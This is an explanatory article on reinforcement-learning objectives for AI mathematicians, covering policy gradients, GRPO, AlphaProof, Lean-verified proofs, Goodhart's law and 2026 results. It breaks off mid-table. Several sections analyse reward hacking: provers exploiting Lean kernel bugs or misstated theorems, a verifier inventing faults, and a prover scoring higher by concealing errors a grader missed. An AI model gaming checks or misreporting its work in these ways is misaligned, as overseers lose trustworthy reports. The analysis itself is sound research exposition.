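# Reinforcement-learning objectives for an AI mathematician and scientist

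## Rewards, goals and proxies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the system so that it does more of what earned high rewards. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, compares the method to operant conditioning in psychology, where an animal repeats actions that bring rewards and drops those that do not.

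Reinforcement learning's best-known early successes came in games such as Go and StarCraft II. Interest in using it for mathematics and science comes partly from a limit on the other main way of training AI, imitating human writing. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people already know, so no human text contains them. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system must learn from its own attempts to find them. David Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains an AI mathematician or scientist this way has to decide what to reward, which is much harder for science than for Go.

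### How training with rewards works

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the system that learns, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $S_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $R_{t+1}$. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a move. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) applies this scheme to mathematical discovery, where the state includes the definitions, propositions and proofs that the agent has collected so far, and an action adds to the collection or removes from it. For a language model, an action can be as small as writing the next word.

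The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi_\theta(S_t,a_t)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a_t$ in state $S_t$. Here $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, which in a neural network are the weights.

A good move may pay off only much later, so the agent maximises the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

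The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts in full if it comes at the next step, but counts for only 0.12 if it comes twenty steps after that. Chance affects both the actions and the environment, so the objective is the expected return $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G_0]$, an average over all possible outcomes. Designers can instead use an undiscounted sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, or the average reward per step.

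One common family of training methods, policy gradients, compares each action with the agent's usual performance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard definition of this comparison, the advantage: $A(S,a) = Q(S,a) - V(S)$. Here $Q$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $S$, and $V$ is the expected return from $S$ under the policy's normal mix of actions. The update is then

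$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(S_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(S_t,a_t)$$

The last factor is the direction to shift the weights $\theta$ to make that action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Suppose a theorem-proving agent has two methods, induction and contradiction, and picks each half the time. Induction succeeds on 80% of its problems and contradiction on 20%, and a success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5, so induction has an advantage of +0.3 and contradiction of −0.3. If the policy keeps one adjustable score per method and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, an average update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of induction from 50% to about 57%. Further updates move it towards 100%.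 The updates don't take into account why induction succeeded, so if its successes came from a bug in the program that marks the proofs, they would make the policy more likely to exploit the bug.

### "Reward is enough"

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, shows that a simple reward can produce many skills. Earlier Go researchers had split the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. From this it learned all those skills together, including openings that were new to human players.

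In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) generalised from such cases. They hypothesised that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. On this view, the choice of reward hardly affects whether intelligence emerges, provided the environment is rich. Their example is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and build a corporation.

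In *DeepMind scientists*, TechTalks' report on the paper, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat objected that reinforcement learning starts from a set of possible actions and a reward that somebody has already specified, so the hypothesis leaves out the problem of general intelligence, which is how to supply them. In a longer reply, TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he added that rewards select among available actions and cannot create them. AlphaZero's designers, for example, gave it the rules, the list of legal moves and a search method.

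AI systems have improved greatly since 2021, and the doubt about whether rewards can drive broad ability has weakened. But the objection that the hypothesis does not say which reward to choose remains as strong as before. An agent that learned geology and management in order to collect pebbles would use that knowledge to collect pebbles. Silver and Sutton conceded in 2025 that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, produce an AI that people can steer. They proposed using a neural network as the reward function. It would select and combine measurements from the world according to the user's request, and the user's later feedback would correct it.

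### The wish, the reward and the learned goal

A laboratory might want an agent to find true explanations of disease, and its designers might give the agent a reward of 1 for every hypothesis that a stored set of patient data confirms. The trained agent might look for true explanations, but it might equally look for hypotheses that fit those particular patients, or for anything that makes the scoring program output a 1. What the designers want, the reward function they wrote and the goal the trained system ended up with are three different things. People often use the word "objective" for all of them, which hides two separate ways to fail.

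A reward can fail to express the designer's goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the designer who holds the goal and the agent that learns as separate parties, which gives a test of whether a reward expresses that goal. The reward passes if it ranks any two policies in the same order as the designer would. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that certain natural tasks have no equivalent in any single-number reward that depends only on the present situation. These include tasks with several objectives, tasks that call for caution about risk, and tasks that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For most goals in science, the obstacle is simply that nobody can write down the designer's ranking.

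The learned goal can also differ from the reward, even when the reward is perfect, because the agent is rewarded only for its behaviour in situations that come up during training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) makes this point formally. Many goals fit the same training rewards, since changing the value a goal assigns to situations outside the training data does not affect how well it fits.

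Researchers disagree about which goals a system acquires through training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists the main positions. Some researchers expect powerful systems to pursue reward for its own sake. Others think reward only instills a set of context-dependent habits, and a third group thinks training could produce an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for each prediction is that such a system would behave in ways that score well in training. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records part of this debate, in which the writer Gwern maintained that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, reports early signs of motivations that resemble reward-seeking. Language models are also shaped by first learning to predict huge amounts of human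 text, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* traces the human-like character of AI assistants partly to that phase.

The dispute matters in practice because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a system is deployed. In the disease laboratory, the truth-seeker and the score-seeker look alike until someone gives them a question for which there is no stored data. How a scientific goal might then lead to harm depends on what the agent can do.

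### Why science is a hard case

In Go, designers can reward exactly what they want, a win, because the rules define it and a program can detect it. A reader commenting on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton, adds that games were easy to secure against cheating, so designers could train on vast amounts of self-play without worrying about the reward. Silver and Sutton themselves say that the game-playing systems never crossed the gap between closed problems with one precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

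Some scientific work resembles a game. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for a stronger material could take its reward from measurements of tensile strength, and one trying to reduce global warming could take its reward from carbon dioxide levels. They call such rewards grounded because they come from the world rather than from a human judge's opinion of a plan. In both examples, though, a person has already chosen the question, and much of the progress in science comes from choosing which questions to ask.

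Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards in mathematics. When somebody gives the agent a theorem to prove, the reward is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from outside and is known in advance. But a mathematician often has to find both the statement and its proof, and then no outside task supplies the reward. The agent needs an intrinsic reward, computed from its own activity. The simplest version rewards the agent whenever it reaches a state it has not seen before. Curiosity rewards refine this idea. It works for learning a maze but fails in mathematics, where new states are far too easy to reach.

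A calculation in the same essay shows how easily an agent can produce new theorems. If it starts with ten proved statements and joins them in pairs with the word "and", it gets about $10^2$ new provable statements, ignoring small factors. Repeating the step on the results gives about $10^4$, and a third round gives about $10^8$ correct, novel theorems that nobody would want to read.

Barkeshli and colleagues conclude that, unlike in most AI tasks, nobody knows what objective to optimise. An agent can be rewarded for finding a given proof, since a proof checker can detect success, but how to reward the invention of a useful concept remains an open research problem. They do suggest a way to reintroduce outside tasks. The designer would choose a natural class of problems, such as equations that require whole-number solutions, draw an unlimited supply at random, and reward the agent for each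 one that it solves or shows to be intrinsically hard. Developing theories that help with the equations would then earn the agent more reward. The choice of equations would still reflect somebody's judgement about which mathematics matters.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Designers cannot measure scientific value directly, so they reward a proxy, which is something they can measure and expect to correlate with it. Papers, citations, solved problems and experts' scores are all proxies for scientific progress. People often value the proxy for what it leads to, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses the resulting error, in which an AI agent confuses a person's instrumental goals with their final ones.

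This example uses three invented research results. The proxy is the number of papers each result yields, and the real value is the score out of ten that well-informed scientists would give it twenty years later.

| Result | Papers (proxy) | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| A lemma that closes a gap in a known argument | 1 | 4 |
| A new method that other groups take up | 3 | 9 |
| One small data set, sliced into many thin reports | 8 | 1 |

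Picking a result at random gives an average value of 4.7. A funder who selects weakly on paper count, dropping only the result with the fewest papers, does slightly better, since the other two average 5. A funder who selects as strongly as possible, keeping only the result with the most papers, gets the sliced data set, which has a value of 1, the lowest of the three. The paper count is informative between the first two results but not at the top of the scale, where strong selection takes its picks.

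This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who first made the observation about monetary policy. The usual wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection strongly, and the policy also keeps producing new candidates that resemble the last high scorers. When a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward, researchers call it reward hacking. It is possible whenever some change of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected value, as switching from the new method to the sliced data does in the table. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* adds that a reward learned from data instead of written by hand can still be hacked, because it is also a proxy and might overlook side effects.

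Human researchers have long worked with proxies. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) explains that this used to do limited damage because progress on the different aims of mathematics was correlated. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique. Other researchers then took up the technique, students learned it, textbooks covered it and people found applications for it. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress on the other aims.

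Tao expects AI to make these aims diverge, for a technical and an economic reason. The technical reason is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and what it is meant to measure. The economic reason is that the AI industry's financial incentives favour achievements a company can demonstrate and quote, which are mostly the old proxies. The technical reason is weaker where a computer checks every step of a proof, because looking correct is not enough to pass. The economic reason still applies fully, and pursuing the proxy has become cheaper. In the second batch of First Proof, a test built from ten research problems with unpublished solutions, seven problems received an acceptable answer from at least one of four AI systems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

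Tao tries to write down the goal of problem-solving and adds conditions as each version falls short. "Solve as many open problems as possible" invites false proofs, so someone must verify them. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. The online database of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. So the goal must include clear exposition. But if the exposition makes hard steps read as smoothly as routine ones, readers can't tell where to slow down. Tao therefore adds that other mathematicians must digest and accept the result, and finally that it must enter the definitive theory of the field, the form in which students learn it. Tao thinks this last stage is the most valuable and the least open to optimisation by AI.

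It is also the slowest, because a mathematical community can take decades to absorb a theorem. A training run needs its rewards within minutes or days, so a designer who accepts Tao's final version of the goal still has to reward something much earlier in the chain.

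## Rewarding proofs that a computer can check

When a math problem has a known answer, or when the solver writes a proof in a language such as Lean, a program can mark the attempt right or wrong without a human reader. The result usually arrives fast enough to use as a reward during training. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

### The training loop

In the simplest setting, the designers collect problems with known final answers. A language model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares the final line of each solution with the stored answer. The solution receives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the matching solutions more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way in *DeepSeek-R1*, adding only a reward for laying out the answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024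 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is trivial, but a bad argument can still reach the right number and earn the full reward. This is much less likely in Lean, where a core program called the kernel checks the finished proof down to the basic rules of logic. The theorem's statement is written as code, and the model builds the proof from tactics, which are small programs that each advance the argument by a step. The proof can use anything in Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

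A common way to turn the marks into an update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Policy-gradient methods need an estimate of the agent's usual performance, and many of them train a second network to supply it. GRPO uses the model's other attempts at the same problem instead. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

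$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes the words of the two successful attempts more likely and those of the other six less likely. It reinforces successes more strongly when they are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.65.

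GRPO also limits the size of each step. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a word's new probability to its old one, the update maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a word from a successful attempt brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. All the words in an attempt share one advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful proof gets the same credit as the key idea. Only repetition over many problems can separate them.

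### Problems of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get both successes and failures in a group of eight only 0.8% of the time. This rises to 57% at a success rate of 10%, and to 99% at 50%.

Hard proofs are at the bad end of this range. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that rewards in theorem proving are extremely sparse because a single wrong step can ruin an attempt. Designers can respond by choosing problems that the model solves some of the time, or by making easier versions of the ones it cannot solve. Google DeepMind did both for AlphaProof, its prover from 2024.

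### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which doesn't use GRPO, as a descendant of AlphaZero. A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program uses these outputs to explore a tree of possible proofs.

The reward is −1 for each tactic, so a 12-tactic proof has a return of −12, and shorter proofs are favoured. When a proof splits into independent parts, only the longest part counts. Parts of 5 and 9 tactics give −9, while two parts of 7 give −7, even though the total length is the same. This encourages the agent to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty. The network learns only from successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with a small share of human proofs from Mathlib.

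A language model supplied the problems by translating about 1 million from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, and in a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the model got 60% right on a single try. Hubert and colleagues could tolerate these errors because a mistranslated statement is still precise, so the agent can try to prove or disprove it. A scheduling program chose at random whether the agent would attempt a proof or a disproof. It favoured new problems and problems that the agent had solved in some but not all recent attempts, and it allowed more search after failures.

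On the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after it received the problem. Google's Gemini model wrote simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems, and automatic edits added more, until each original problem had hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then ran its usual learning loop on the variants and the original problem together. This produced large gains on past IMO problems (excluding geometry) and on problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, but it took a lot of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

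| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A companion system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini produced hundreds of guesses and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them.

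### Formal provers and results in 2026

Later systems have moved well beyond school competitions. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, reported in January 2026 that AxiomProver had solved 8 of the 12 problems during the Putnam competition. The Lean FRO also listed new proofs of open Erdős problems by people working with AI. Harmonic's Aristotle is another prover built around Lean.

Much of the year's largest work consisted of translating known proofs into Lean. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions, also in about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, took 11 days and 13 million lines.

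The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known proof to translate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times the size of Mathlib. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

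In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The best models now score near the maximum on tests made of problems with known answers. FrontierMath is a set of difficult original problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it also set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability. Epoch has since turned to unsolved problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes 68 Erdős problems, all open in August 2026 and stated in Lean, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

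There is no public information on how much of this success comes from verifiable rewards. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without specifying what the reinforcement learning rewarded. Accounts of the Riemann proof describe how Alpöge used Claude, not how Anthropic trained it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He may be right, but his claim assumes that the success came mostly from training on testable tasks, which the proof alone doesn't establish.

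### New ability or more reliable ability?

Researchers disagree about what the loop adds to a model. Some think the base model, which has only learned to predict text, can already solve the problems sometimes, and training just makes it succeed more often. Others think training lets the model find solutions the base model would never have found.

The usual test, pass@k, gives both models $k$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256. Training that raises the 2% to 90% would make the model much more useful, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

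Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when $k$ was large. Training had narrowed the range of problems that the models could solve at all. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from habits that the model already had. Llama and OLMo models didn't benefit in the same way, so the finding is partly specific to Qwen.

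When $k$ is large, a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained models kept their lead. Longer training also seems to help. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed in every attempt.

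AlphaProof's training records support the same conclusion. The final agent solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 search simulations each, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. Slides from a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, give a more extreme example from algebra. It involves the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, which is that a fixed set of moves can always simplify certain descriptions of the trivial group, the group with one element, to the standard one. An agent trained on instances running from easy to hard solved more than 700 from one family, and one solution was 1,546 moves long. With 12 possible moves at each step, there are about $10^{1668}$ sequences of that length. This rules out blind guessing, though an untrained policy might have had better odds.

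The two positions are closer than they look when a solution has many steps. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. The model will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will complete the proof 12% of the time. Training has only made existing skills more reliable, yet the model now solves a problem it would almost never have solved before. GRPO can reinforce only solutions that the model generates, but each round of training changes which solutions it generates in the next.

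The results of 2026 make it hard to argue that current systems only repeat what they have read, but they don't show how much the reward contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that Claude could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Guidance explains less about the large set of results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. To settle the dispute for these models, someone would have to test the versions from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of attempts.

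### Misstated theorems

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the code expresses what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. It states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A prover rewarded for disproofs as well as proofs would be rewarded for a one-line disproof of this statement, even though Fermat's actual theorem is true.

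Provers have "solved" real open problems through such gaps. In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 within hours. Tao explained soon afterwards that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and had left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the version without the condition, which follows from a known result. Erdős problem 728 had a similar gap. The task is to find whole numbers such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, with $a+b$ exceeding $n$ by a certain margin. The original wording allowed $a = b = n$, which makes the two expressions equal. Solvers had to exclude such cases before they could give an AI the problem Erdős presumably intended.

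Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the advertised theorem. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. By Xena's count, about 38 of these files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

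Checking a statement by eye can also take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes the computer's check, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false.

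A faulty statement does less harm in training than in a published claim. AlphaProof's scheduler never retried disproved statements and gave low priority to those the agent had mastered, so the agent could not earn rewards indefinitely from a loophole in one problem. A loophole that recurred across thousands of translations would be more serious, because the agent could learn to look for it.

### Flaws in the checker

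In July 2026 the programmer Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers $N$ with $3N+1$ always leads to 1. Lean accepted the proof even though it was wrong. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to Lean's kernel, which failed to check some of the parameters in certain definitions that refer to themselves. A proof could include a badly formed expression in those parameters and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

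An older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug of its own. Kumar believed this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a short version of the exploit.

Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of proof assistants, was pessimistic about independent checkers in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), writing that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Soon afterwards, OpenAI used a specialised AI to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. According to de Moura, the independent checker nanoda caught every mistake the AI found, which weakens Paulson's point.

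Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean displaying its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The cause was a bug in a function that cuts up text strings.

Training makes such flaws more dangerous because the agent submits millions of attempts and the update reinforces whatever passes. AlphaProof's designers had introduced one themselves by including a private axiom in the training environment that could temporarily close any unfinished goal. They therefore checked every finished proof with a standard copy of Lean and confirmed that the proof used only the three accepted axioms.

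Since October 2026, Lean has come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to train against a single checker.

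### Correct results of little value

Even with a correct statement and a sound checker, the reward doesn't measure a theorem's importance, so choosing what to prove calls for a different reward. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would earn the same reward of 1 as a proof of two old theorems joined by "and". AlphaProof's reward does distinguish between proofs, but only by length. In practice, people judge importance when they pick the problems. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that AI's greatest successes in mathematics have been solutions to long-standing fixed problems, which mathematicians had already singled out.

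A proof can also pass the checker without anyone being able to follow it. According to Alpöge, written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a readable guide, which reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement. The guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright, although Lean had certified the full proof.

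Some experts want to slow down the production of formal mathematics for related reasons. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. Rewarding each accepted proof encourages speed and volume. Rewarding clarity as well requires a judge that can read an argument and assess how clear it is, which a proof checker cannot do.

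## Rewarding reasoning that another model grades

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot read. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the answer, but the working may still be wrong. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in a small Qwen model they had trained on final answers alone. With 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME, the model found the right answer at least once for about 58% of the problems, but a sound argument for only 26.7%.

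In some of these solutions the argument breaks down but the correct answer follows anyway, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. The model may have remembered the answer. When they made it answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of the problems where the reasoning had failed in other ways. Rewarding final answers reinforces this kind of recall as much as reasoning. Leading models of 2025 had the same fault to a lesser degree. On questions chosen because the small model had solved them only by faulty reasoning, the argument was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 solutions with correct answers, and in 12 of 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini.

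Many proof problems have no final answer to check. Designers therefore have a language model, called a grader, read the whole argument and score it, and they use the score as the reward.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write proofs in ordinary language and to grade them. The grader, which they call a verifier, lists a proof's faults and then gives it a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs to provide the training data. If the expert's score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the verifier earns

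$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and justify it with faults that it had made up. Experts therefore marked the verifier's criticism as well, and Shao and colleagues used these marks to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's full reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

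where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Since the terms multiply, invented faults now reduce the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, although the meta-verifier itself did the measuring. The verifier's scores became no more accurate.

The prover has to write a proof and then an evaluation of that proof, ending in a score. If the verifier gives the proof $s$ and the prover gives it $s'$, the prover earns

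$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\, R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is now the quality of the prover's evaluation. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming the right layout and full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
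| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that submits a failed proof earns 0.24 if it rates the proof as wrong and nothing if it rates it as correct. The best way to earn more is to find and fix a proof's faults before submitting it. Shao and colleagues added the self-assessment because their earlier provers tended to rate their own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

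However, the reward measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so a prover can lose reward for reporting an error that the verifier missed. Suppose the verifier gives a proof with a fatal error a score of 1. A prover that reports the error and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that doesn't mention the error and gives itself 1 can earn the full reward.

In tests, the model generated 64 proofs of each hard problem, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the top proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results depend on both the training and a very large search, so they don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

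### The Principia models

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses graders in two ways. In one, the grader only compares final answers. The paper's Principia Collection contains 248,748 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems and answered each one eight times. An answer became the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it.

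Such answers are hard for a program to mark because the same object can be written in many forms. For example, the rule-based checker math-verify treated $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and $-4\mathrm{i}n$ as different. Aggarwal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the collection with three checkers and tested them on a separate set of problems, PrincipiaBench. They also measured how often each checker's verdicts matched people's on 168 answers that math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model had marked differently.

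| Checker used in training | Agreement with people on disputed answers | PrincipiaBench score |
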